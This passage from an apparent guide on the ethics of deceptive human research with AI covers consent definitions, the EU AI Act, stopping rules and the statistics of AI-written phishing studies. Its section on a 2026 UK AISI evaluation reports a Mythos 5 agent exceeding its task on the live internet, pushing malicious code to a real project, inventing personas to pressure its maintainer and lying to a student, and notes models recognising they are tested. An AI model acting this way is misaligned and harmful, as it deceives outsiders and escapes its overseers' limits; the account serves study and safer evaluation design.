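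In the second case, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed website operators under invented names in late 2021, asking how their sites handled requests under privacy laws. Some emails cited a section of California law and asked for an answer within 45 days. Operators of small sites took this for a legal threat, and some paid for a lawyer's advice. Princeton's committee had decided beforehand that the study wasn't human-subjects research. After the complaints, the lead researcher apologised, stopped the study and promised to delete the responses.

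Both decisions are easier to understand given that the American definition describes a human subject as someone *about whom* researchers obtain information. A team can say that it is studying how a software project reviews code, or how websites comply with a law, and that the people involved are only its source of information. Canada's definition would probably have covered the Linux study, because it includes anyone whose responses to a researcher's interventions help to answer the research question. It might not have covered the website study, because TCPS 2 doesn't count staff as participants when they provide information about their organisation in the ordinary course of their work.

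This gap matters more with AI, because an AI agent can write to ten thousand charities, shops or software projects in an afternoon, and its owners can describe the exercise as a study of organisations. But people still open the messages and worry about them. A simple safeguard is to treat everyone who may have to respond to a false message as a participant, whatever the legal definition.

Committees may also lack the expertise to spot the harm. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* reports that review boards are typically not equipped to judge security research and sometimes decline to review it. From 2022, the security conference planned to send papers that raise significant ethical concerns to its own ethics committee, which could reject them regardless of technical merit. University approval wouldn't exempt papers from this review.

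*A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024), a later kernel study, shows how to approach the same volunteers properly. The researchers sent the maintainers real fixes and reported whether the fixes were accepted. Their faculty's ethics committee granted a waiver because the study would not deceive anyone. The researchers also followed guidelines from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, under which developers consent to receiving contributions made in good faith.

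### Companies, journalists and governments

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote very slightly fewer positive words themselves, and the same was true of negative posts and words. Facebook hadn't asked the users, and the 2014 paper on the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

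Two of the three authors were linked to Cornell University. Its ethics committee decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, noting that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Both positions were defensible under the rules, but as a result no ethics committee considered whether it was acceptable to try to make people sadder.

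An AI company could use the same division of labour today. It could run a covert persuasion test on its own users and pass the data to a university, whose committee would review only the analysis of existing records. Committees can prevent this by asking who designed the intervention. If the university's researchers helped to design it, the committee should review the whole study.

Several other groups fall outside the Common Rule:

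- Employers that send phishing tests to train their staff usually aren't doing research in the rule's sense, and neither are the security firms that run the tests for them.
- Journalists don't normally have federal funding. The rule also excludes journalism that focuses on the specific people it collects information about, although the scam-email test by Reuters was closer to an experiment than to that kind of reporting.
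- AI developers that pay for their own studies can choose whether to have a committee and who sits on it.
- US government agencies do have to follow the rule in research by their own staff. But it excludes authorised operations in support of national security, and each agency decides what those are.

Some AI developers have set up reviews anyway. Google DeepMind, for example, has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee that reviews its experiments on people. The American rules for universities are a useful minimum standard for such committees. They require a member from outside the institution and bar anyone with a conflicting interest from reviewing the study. A committee made up entirely of employees doesn't meet the first requirement, and employees who hold shares in the company arguably have a conflicting interest.

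The clearest published example from a government evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute's *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about politics. The institute's Research Assurance board and committees at the University of Oxford and MIT approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. This is more scrutiny than most persuasion research gets, but these approvals don't show how the institute's board would treat a proposal to test people without telling them.

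### Permissions a committee cannot give

An ethics committee can excuse researchers from asking for consent under its own rules. It can't excuse them from anyone else's.

Online communities often have their own research rules. In 2024, a British team published an analysis of posts from r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum about living with the disorder. The forum required researchers to get its moderators' approval, and the team never asked for it. The team reported in the paper that it had ethical approval, but retracted the paper after complaints. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* quotes a moderator who called the intrusion "particularly violating" for people who struggle with paranoia. The team had only read existing posts, and a study in which an AI joins the conversation needs the moderators' approval even more.

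After learning about the paper, the moderators polled their users, who voted to keep the approval rule. The moderators also added a tag that let people opt out of research, but nobody used it. Users who objected to research may not have seen a need for the tag, since they had just voted to have moderators decide for them.

AI companies' terms generally forbid generating phishing emails, so a team studying phishing needs the provider's agreement or a model it can legitimately run itself. Social networks commonly ban fake accounts and automated collection of profiles.

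Data protection law covers material that the Common Rule does not. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a public staff page contains personal data, and using AI to read it and tailor an email counts as processing those data. A team in Europe needs a legal basis for this, which a committee's waiver of consent doesn't provide. The team normally has to tell people within a month that it has collected their data from another source. An exception applies where telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, which could cover the period before a phishing test ends. But the GDPR as adopted has no equivalent exception for data that researchers collect directly from people, such as a record of their clicks. That record may therefore be a bigger legal problem than the scraped profiles, and the team should raise it with the university's data protection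 officer before going to the committee.

Voice calls are even riskier in the United States. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one to call a mobile phone. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per call. If the example team replaced its 2,000 emails with unannounced AI calls to mobiles, it could owe $1 million even if its committee had approved the study. A study with volunteers can avoid this by asking them to agree to calls that may use an artificial voice, without telling them which calls will use one or when to expect them.

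### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This probably covers a persuasion model that a team trains for an experiment. It doesn't cover an ordinary commercial chatbot, because nobody built that chatbot solely for research. The exemption is less clear for the common case, in which researchers build a bot for a single study on top of a commercial model. The bot may qualify even though the model doesn't, but a team shouldn't rely on this without legal advice.

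The act also exempts testing of AI systems before they reach the market, but that exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

For a study that isn't exempt, four articles matter:

| Article | What it requires | What it means for a deceptive experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Also bans AI that exploits age, disability or poverty to similar effect | A test email with a harmless link should be safe. A chatbot that talks patients out of their medication is not |
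| 50 | Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | A bot that poses as a person breaks this rule unless the research exemption applies |
| 60 | Sets conditions for testing certain high-risk AI systems in the real world, including approval from a public authority | Does not normally apply to phishing research. Could apply to tests of AI meant to influence how people vote |
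| 61 | Participants in those tests must give informed consent after learning about the nature and objectives of the test | Leaves no room for hiding the purpose |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and the duty in Article 50 to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The act originally set the same date for Articles 60 and 61. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most duties for high-risk systems, so a team planning an election study should check the current text.

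Article 50 affects impersonation experiments most directly. Participants must receive the notice by their first interaction, so a debriefing is too late. A European team without the research exemption could still tell volunteers that some of their conversation partners will be AI systems and ask them to guess which. It is uncertain whether that general notice satisfies the article.

The standard argument for deception is that asking for consent would ruin the test. The consent rules for real-world testing allow an exception on these grounds only for AI systems used in law enforcement. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on participants, and the testers must delete participants' personal data afterwards.

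## Preventing harm while the study runs

An ethics committee approves a plan before anyone knows how people will react to it. Once an AI starts writing to real people, the team has to notice harm quickly, and it should have decided beforehand what would lead it to stop the study.

### What can go wrong

| Harm | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | A widow gets a message that mentions her late husband | Screen out vulnerable people, ban some topics and run a complaint line |
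| False advice | A chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine | Have a person approve messages before they go out |
| Leaked profiles | Someone steals the notes that the AI compiled on each participant | Delete each profile on a date fixed in advance |
| Harm to an impersonated organisation | Customers flood a real bank with calls about a fake letter | Invent the organisation, or get the real one's permission |
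| Harm to bystanders | A participant forwards a test email to a friend | Limit the AI to a fixed list of contacts, and put an explanation behind every link |

If a person approves every email and spends two minutes on each, 500 emails take about 17 hours. The 7,741 tailored emails in Czybik and colleagues' study, one for each employee, would take about 260. A team that can't spare the time should run a smaller study. Reviewers also need written criteria, because someone looking only for insults will approve a comment that is polite but false. The Zurich team said that people checked its AI's comments on Reddit, yet the accounts still claimed invented identities.

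In a live conversation, software can hold back any reply that mentions medicines, money or self-harm until a person has read it. Having a person approve every reply would cause delays that participants would notice.

The mail server should refuse to send to any address that is not on the contact list. Telling the AI whom it may write to is a much weaker safeguard.

The team can easily screen volunteers by asking at sign-up whether they have recently lost money to fraud or been bereaved. If participants don't know they are being studied, someone who already knows them has to remove names, as a personnel department could do for staff on sick leave. If screening removes the people most likely to fall for a scam, the measured rate will be too low, so the team should report how many people it excluded.

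People who don't know about a study will call their bank, the police or the IT help desk instead of the study's complaint line, so the team needs to brief those offices before sending the first message. Whoever answers the calls should have the authority to stop the messages immediately.

### A stopping rule for 500 people

Suppose 500 volunteers over 65 have agreed to receive some emails that aren't what they seem. The team writes to five groups of 100, each from a different town, and debriefs one group before starting the next. Every week it asks all participants whether anything has worried them. It sets these limits in advance:

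| What the team counts | The study stops at |
|---|---|
| Serious harm, such as losing money, changing medical treatment or talking of self-harm because of a message | 1 case |
| Messages to anyone who isn't on the contact list | 1 case |
| Distress, such as lost sleep or a frightened call to a bank | 4 people in the first group, or 10 in total |
| Withdrawals after the debriefing | 18 people in the first group |

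One case of serious harm shows that a safeguard failed, even though it is little evidence of how common such cases are. The next group of participants would be relying on the same safeguard.

The distress limits depend on a value judgement. This team told its committee to expect distress in about 1% of participants, or five people, and the team and committee agreed that 3% would be unacceptable. If the true rate is 1%, the two limits together stop the study less than 5% of the time. If it is 3%, they stop it about 94% of the time. A single limit of 6 people would stop the study 38% of the time at the acceptable 1% rate. A single limit of 15 would let it finish 46% of the time at the unacceptable 3% rate. The separate limit for the first group matters most when the messages cause much more distress than expected. At a true rate of 5%, it has a 74% chance of stopping the study before the other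 400 people receive any messages.

The withdrawal limit is a check on an earlier prediction of how many people would object to the study. Suppose 10% of similar people said in a survey that they would object. If the survey was right and everyone who objected withdrew, a group of 100 would have 18 or more withdrawals only about 1% of the time. The limit is lenient because some people who object won't bother to withdraw.

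The weekly question is important because many upset people never complain. If only one distressed person in four complained, ten complaints would mean about 40 distressed people. A team that relies on complaints alone should therefore stop the study after two or three complaints.

Messages should stop automatically when a limit is reached, and only the committee should be able to restart them, because researchers in the middle of a study have an incentive to explain complaints away. A study that finishes without serious harm doesn't prove that a larger one would be safe. If none of 500 people are seriously harmed, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 people in a study of 10,000.

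### What an autonomous agent adds

These safeguards assume that the researchers know who will receive the messages. An AI agent, which uses tools and works through many steps without approval for each one, can choose its own recipients if it has internet access. Nobody has screened those people or asked for their consent, and they have no complaint line. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government evaluator, during a test that had nothing to do with persuading people.

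AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

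In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented several people online to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. It also emailed developers under false names.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the code and posted a public warning. Two accounts run by the agent contradicted him. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir doubted his conclusion until he tested the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer then rejected the code. In a Reuters interview that Carrier Management republished, Demir said he had taken the agent for a person "because it was clearly lying to me".

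The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day. AISI worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. It also contacted the others affected, and published its report on 4 August.

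AISI drew three lessons:

- Evaluators should have to justify internet access each time, and control it tightly when they grant it.
- Monitoring should watch a test as it runs and be able to block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task is solvable as intended.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

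### What research ethics has to say about it

Nobody planned to deceive Demir or the maintainer, so there was no proposal for a committee to review, no consent form and no list of participants. AISI was studying AI models, so even the American definition of a human subject would probably not have covered the people its agents wrote to. The Linux and website studies got past committees for a similar reason, although their researchers chose to mislead people.

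A committee that knew about the Linux case should have refused a proposal to send a maintainer malicious code and back it up with invented reviewers. The same thing happened to a volunteer in AISI's test, and nobody had to ask permission first. AISI didn't intend this, which matters when judging its character but makes little difference to the person being lied to.

Asking whether AISI took reasonable care is therefore more useful than asking whether the deception was justified. Researchers have to minimise foreseeable risks to outsiders as well as to participants. AISI chose to connect hacking agents to the internet without filters or live monitoring, and Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had told the agents what was off limits online. Someone could have reviewed those design decisions. An evaluator that connects an agent to the internet should have to say who the agent could reach and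 what would stop it, much as a phishing team has to describe its recipients.

Notifying the people affected partly debriefed them, since they learned what had happened and who was responsible. But their conversations also became research data. AISI's later investigation used unredacted transcripts, though only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could see them. People who never agreed to a test should get a say in how researchers use their words, as participants do after a planned deception.

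### How well AISI's account holds up

In its report, AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. The agents did not break out of their secure environment, the models ran in configurations that aren't available to the public, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI also admits it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

Some of the reassurance is too generous. AISI says the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, which is true of the 122 runs taken together. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten bad runs were by Mythos 5, which means about one in five of its 43 runs went wrong. AISI also calls the evaluation "controlled", although one outsider raised the alarm about the malicious code and another refused it. And "no harm" leaves out a student's doubts about his own judgement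 and the hours people spent dealing with a fake dispute.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI replies, in effect, that it did not expect behaviour this severe. Both can be right, because the invented reviewers were hard to predict, but it was foreseeable that an agent built to attack computers might attack the wrong ones. AISI says it already uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the safeguard was available.

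Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes three other outsiders. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to calling the agents rogue, because that risks obscuring the human decisions behind the incident. The lack of monitoring is the strongest of these criticisms, since it applies even if nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

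AISI's report pointed to a badly configured task as one cause of the agents' misbehavior. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs even with the right instructions.

The early report also left open whether the model knew its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI investigated this by replaying the incident with simulated responses. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it usually answered correctly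 that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Instructions clearly help, but a study that relies on them alone has a serious gap. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The replays also had the old problem of participants guessing what a study is about. In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while newer Anthropic models rarely or never did. The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested for good behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Moving a test off the internet protects the public but may make the result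 less realistic.

AISI and Anthropic both had a stake in these findings, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and conditions for stopping.

Other evaluators have reached outsiders through agents they meant to keep offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. So an evaluator should test whether agents can reach the internet before the first run, and keep logs complete enough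 to find out later whom an agent contacted.

A stopping rule based on complaints would not have helped at AISI. Demir complained in public, but he could not have known that a British government laboratory was responsible, and AISI learned of the problem from the network traffic. A stopping rule for an agent has to be triggered by what the agent does, starting with its first attempt to contact someone who isn't on the list.

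## Measuring whether people fall for AI-written phishing

A phishing study can have ethics approval and harm nobody but still give a misleading result. The result is nearly always a click rate, which depends on who received the emails, how many each person got and how hard the emails were to spot. The best-known figures for AI-written phishing, 54% and 11%, come from two studies of volunteers. Employers' tests on their own staff have far larger samples, but the staff rarely agreed to take part.

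### Two studies on volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited their 101 volunteers with flyers and mailing lists around universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The sign-up survey asked for each person's university and field of work. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups:

- The control group received an edited piece of real spam, which offered a research workshop for a fee.
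- The human-expert group received an invitation to join a research project, supposedly from an eminent academic. The researchers wrote it themselves and sent everyone in the group the same text.
- For the AI group, an AI agent searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an individual email from it.
- For the group that combined AI with human help, the process was the same, but two researchers could correct the profile or the email before it went out.

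Afterwards the researchers told everyone about the hidden click tracking, the four groups, and how their public information could expose them to attacks.

The older volunteers in the Reuters study came from a seniors' community in southern California and a computer club in northern California. The 12 people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test each clicked only once.

The counts for the university study below are the ones that fit its published percentages.

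| Emails | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| University study: edited spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| University study: human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| University study: AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| University study: AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |
| Reuters study: AI, one to three emails each | 12 of 108 | 11% | 6% to 18% |

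The human help in the university study may have had no effect. Fourteen people clicked in each AI group, and the percentages differ only because one group had one fewer person. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the group with human help, but most changes affected only one or a few words.

### How wide the intervals are

A 95% interval shows which true click rates are reasonably compatible with the data. If x of n people click, so that p = x/n, the textbook formula is

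p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 14 clicks among 26 people, this gives 54% plus or minus 19 points. The formula breaks down when clicks are rare. None of the Reuters study's 40 emails from the Chinese company DeepSeek's model drew a click, and the formula turns that into 0% plus or minus 0, as if 40 emails could prove that nobody would ever click. Both of Heiding's papers use the Wilson interval instead:

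(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A rate of 14 in 26 (54%) has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 35% to 71%. For DeepSeek's 40 emails, the interval is 0% to 9%.

These intervals are wide, but the university study still shows that the AI emails did better than the spam. The difference was 42 points, and the data are consistent with a gap of 17 to 61. Heiding and colleagues had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect, and this effect was large. But the groups were too small to show that AI matches human experts. Measuring the difference between AI and human experts to within 5 points either way would take about 760 people per group.

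In 11 of the 24 human-expert emails, a formatting error turned the last 25 words into one large link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. But if the error did attract clicks, the intended human email would have had a click rate nearer 38% than 54%, lower than the AI's.

The Reuters study is too small to rank the models that wrote its emails. Meta's model got eight clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok three from 83, Claude one from 22, DeepSeek's model none from 40, and OpenAI's none from 33. Even if Meta's and OpenAI's models were equally good at writing scams, there would be about an 8% chance of all eight clicks going to Meta's emails. The team also sent only nine different emails, so a difference between models could come from what the emails offered, such as free coffee.

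### Why 54% and 11% cannot be compared

The two results can't show that older people resist AI phishing much better than students and academics do, because the studies also differ in almost everything besides age.

The 54% and 11% click rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of people who clicked on a single email and the second is the share who clicked on at least one of up to three. The older group's rate per email was 4.5%.

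The university volunteers also received emails about their own research, and had reason to expect them because the briefing said that the researchers would send emails based on the information people provided. Some may have clicked because a message about a project in their field looked like what they had agreed to receive. The older volunteers had agreed to a behavioural study on emails, and received offers that the AI had not tailored to them individually. Different models wrote the emails too. To learn how age affects clicking, a team would have to recruit both age groups in the same way and randomly assign them emails from the same mix.

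Comparisons over time have similar problems. In Heiding's earlier experiment, described in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), AI-written emails reached a click rate of up to 44% and human-crafted ones up to 79%, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues. The later rates were both 54%. The gap closed mostly because the human rate fell by 25 points, while the AI rate rose by 10.

A click also meant something different in the earlier experiment. The emails offered students a Starbucks gift card, and a footer explained that they came from a research study. Students who clicked did get a gift card, so anyone who read the footer and clicked had accepted a genuine offer. Those who didn't click received the same email again three days later.

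### Why the control email flatters personalisation

The jump from 12% to 54% combines several effects, not just that of letting an AI research each target. The AI emails also made a different offer from the spam, were better written, and used established persuasion techniques. The difference in offers matters because few people want to pay for an unknown workshop, however well the email is written.

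Much of the jump in clicks might have nothing to do with researching individual recipients. The human-expert email was the same for everyone apart from the name, and its writers knew only that the recipients were students or researchers, yet 54% of recipients clicked. In the follow-up questions, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the email, against about 20% for the human-expert email. The details may well have reassured people, but there is no sign that they produced extra clicks.

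Spam filters blocked some of the control group's original spam emails during testing, so Heiding and colleagues dropped those messages and softened the rest until they got through. The filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. Criminals who send crude spam lose many messages before anyone sees them, so the click rate among delivered emails understates the advantage of well-written ones.

A better control would have the same AI write about the same offer without the personal details. Czybik and colleagues came closer to this in their test at a German university, which included generic emails from both an AI and a human. Tailored emails drew clicks from 10% of people and generic ones from about 4%, but most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who clicked less on generic emails than the others did. Among employees with public information, about 7%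 clicked on the generic AI email and about 5% on the generic human one, so tailoring somewhat less than doubled the click rate among comparable people. This comparison still mixes tailoring with topic, since the generic AI email was a survey invitation and the tailored ones were mostly about things like conferences and collaborations.

### How employers test their staff

Company phishing tests are much larger, and most follow the same steps:

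1. The security team picks emails, usually from the library of a company that sells such tests.
2. It adds the emails to a list that the spam filter lets through, so that everyone receives them.
3. Each email contains a link unique to the recipient, and the system records who opens it.
4. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that says they failed a test and explains how to spot phishing.

In workplace phishing tests, management agrees on the staff's behalf. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study that ETH Zurich researchers ran with a company of more than 56,000 employees, whose head of information security started and approved it. Over 15 months, the company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees, who knew that it might run phishing exercises but were not told about the study.

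Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32% of employees clicked at least once. The second figure is higher because each employee received eight emails. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 37% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is lower because some people clicked repeatedly. An employer can therefore make its staff look more or less careful by choosing which figure to report.

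Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a similar test on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Staff received one email a month for eight months in 2023. Nearly 10% clicked in the first month, and by the end 56% had clicked at least once.

### Some emails are much harder to spot than others

UC San Diego Health used ten different emails. Their click rates show how much a result depends on the email:

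| Subject of the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Login account | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

A security manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in February could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything, because staff are much less likely to click on the password email. Subject matter alone doesn't predict difficulty very well, since emails about benefits enrolment and vacation policy differ in difficulty even though both concern what staff get from their employer.

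The same problem affects comparisons of AI with human writers. Of the 45 possible pairs among these ten emails, 33 differ by more than 5 points. A team that tests one AI email against one human email will therefore probably find a gap, even if it makes no difference who wrote them. Testing more people doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of emails. If click rates vary between emails with a standard deviation s, and a team tests k emails of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at least

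s √(2/k).

For the hospital's emails, s, the standard deviation between emails of the same kind, is about 10 points. With one AI email and one human email, the standard error of the difference between them is 14 points. With 20 of each, it is about 3 points, so the interval is still roughly 6 points either way, even if 100,000 people receive the emails. Teams can narrow it by having the AI and the humans write about the same list of topics and comparing the results topic by topic.

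*Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 68,000 test emails across 36 organisations and found large differences in click rates, both between industries and between the stories used in the emails. So a bank can't judge its staff by a hospital's click rate unless both used the same emails, and even then the two workforces may expect different kinds of message.

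### What company tests show about AI

Several teams have run such tests with AI-written emails. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent about 9,000 university employees phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the university. The AI-written emails did as well as those by the university's professional communications staff, and sometimes better. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), Weinz, Zannone and colleagues tested ordinary phishing, AI-written phishing and phishing with QR codes in three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, that study had 36,699 participants, its click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI-written messages sometimes did better than traditional ones.

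The two generic emails at the German university scored 3.7% for the AI and 4.1% for the human. Together with the results above, this is fairly good evidence that an AI can write a mass phishing email as well as a competent person. It is stronger than the evidence from 101 volunteers because it covers tens of thousands of people in several workplaces. But each comparison rests on few emails, so the exact size of any gap means little.

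With tailored emails, however, a human expert did better than the AI. Czybik and colleagues had a senior phishing researcher write 100 emails by hand, with five minutes to look up each target and two minutes to write. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 (24%, with an interval from 17% to 34%) drew a click, well above the 10% for the AI's tailored emails. This need not contradict the tie in the university study, where the human competitor sent everyone one standard invitation. The AI was also weaker in the German test because, for privacy reasons, the researchers used small models that they could run on their own computers. These were already behind the best commercial models at the time, and in a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The 10% is best read as what a cheap, private setup could achieve in 2025, and current models would probably do better.

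The click rates in the German test also depend on the denominator. The 10.0% rate for the AI's tailored emails is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails *sent*, while the rates for generic emails are out of emails *delivered*. Out of delivered emails, the tailored rate would be 10.4%. That difference is small, but one in five of the generic AI emails didn't arrive, so their rate is 3.7% of emails delivered and 3.0% of emails sent.

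### Tests that backfired

In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded, and two days later they learned there was no bonus and that they had to take security training. GoDaddy apologised for being insensitive, but pointed out that the email had imitated real attacks.

In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a phishing test with an email warning of an Ebola case on campus. The university's head of information security apologised for causing unnecessary panic and possibly undermining trust in public health messages.

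Less notorious tests have also caused problems. Lain and colleagues' partner company cancelled a ninth email, a fake request from the chief executive, after it caused internal confusion. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) report that organisations in the European Union have halted tests after a backlash over deceptive emails. In *Phishing your staff*, CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a laboratory study that imitated what happens to employees who click on simulated phishing emails. Some participants got a brief message, some had to take a course, and some lost part of their payment. The researchers concluded that simulated phishing has training benefits but that certain types can harm psychological wellbeing.

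Employers have a reasonable defence. Criminals do send emails about bonuses and epidemics, and one careless click can expose thousands of customers or patients. A hospital has a duty to protect its records, owns its email system, and can require staff to attend fire drills and safety courses without each person's consent. Most employees would probably accept a fake parcel notice on the same grounds.

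The defence doesn't justify imitating every email a criminal might send. Staff fooled by a criminal's fake bonus are angry with the criminal, but if their employer sent it, they learn that its promises about pay may be tricks, and they may hesitate over a genuine one. A false Ebola warning is worse, because people who have been fooled once may ignore a real warning. An employer can teach people about cruel emails by showing them examples in a training session, without deceiving anyone.

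The evidence that training works is also weak. At UC San Diego Health, staff who clicked were randomly assigned to see either one of four kinds of training or only an error page. Across all the emails, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. In Lain and colleagues' study, the groups offered voluntary training clicked more than those not offered it (3,593 times against 3,087). By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed over 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and found that continuous training helped.

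The two randomised studies deserve more weight on this question because training is hard to evaluate from company records. Only people who click get trained, so the trained group contains more people who were already likely to click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains that repeat clicks also mix people who are permanently vulnerable with people whose behaviour has changed. If a company's click rate falls over a year, the cause may be training or emails that were easier to spot.

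Employers can still learn from company tests. Lain and colleagues randomly added a warning banner to some of the emails, and clicks fell by about two thirds. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than a short one. An employer could act on these results immediately, without blaming anyone for clicking.

Employers can justify a phishing test as training only if the training works, and according to the best evidence it barely does. If they instead justify the test by what it can reveal about warnings, training or AI, it is research, and someone outside the security team should review it.

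That review often doesn't happen. Lain and colleagues advised the company on the design but didn't apply to their university's ethics committee because they received only anonymous data. Ho and colleagues did ask their university's committee, which decided that the work wasn't human-subjects research because the hospital had already collected the data. Facebook's experiment with Cornell researchers went without review in much the same way. UC San Diego Health's own security, legal and research compliance teams approved its test, which provided some oversight, but those teams answer to the organisation that wanted the test.

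*What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) showed that outside review is practical. The researchers built their study into a large organisation's regular phishing test and received only anonymous data, but they still got approval from a university ethics committee and the organisation's head of information security. They also tried the emails on 12 members of the security team and then on the 374 people in IT before sending them to everyone, a step that might have stopped the Ebola email.

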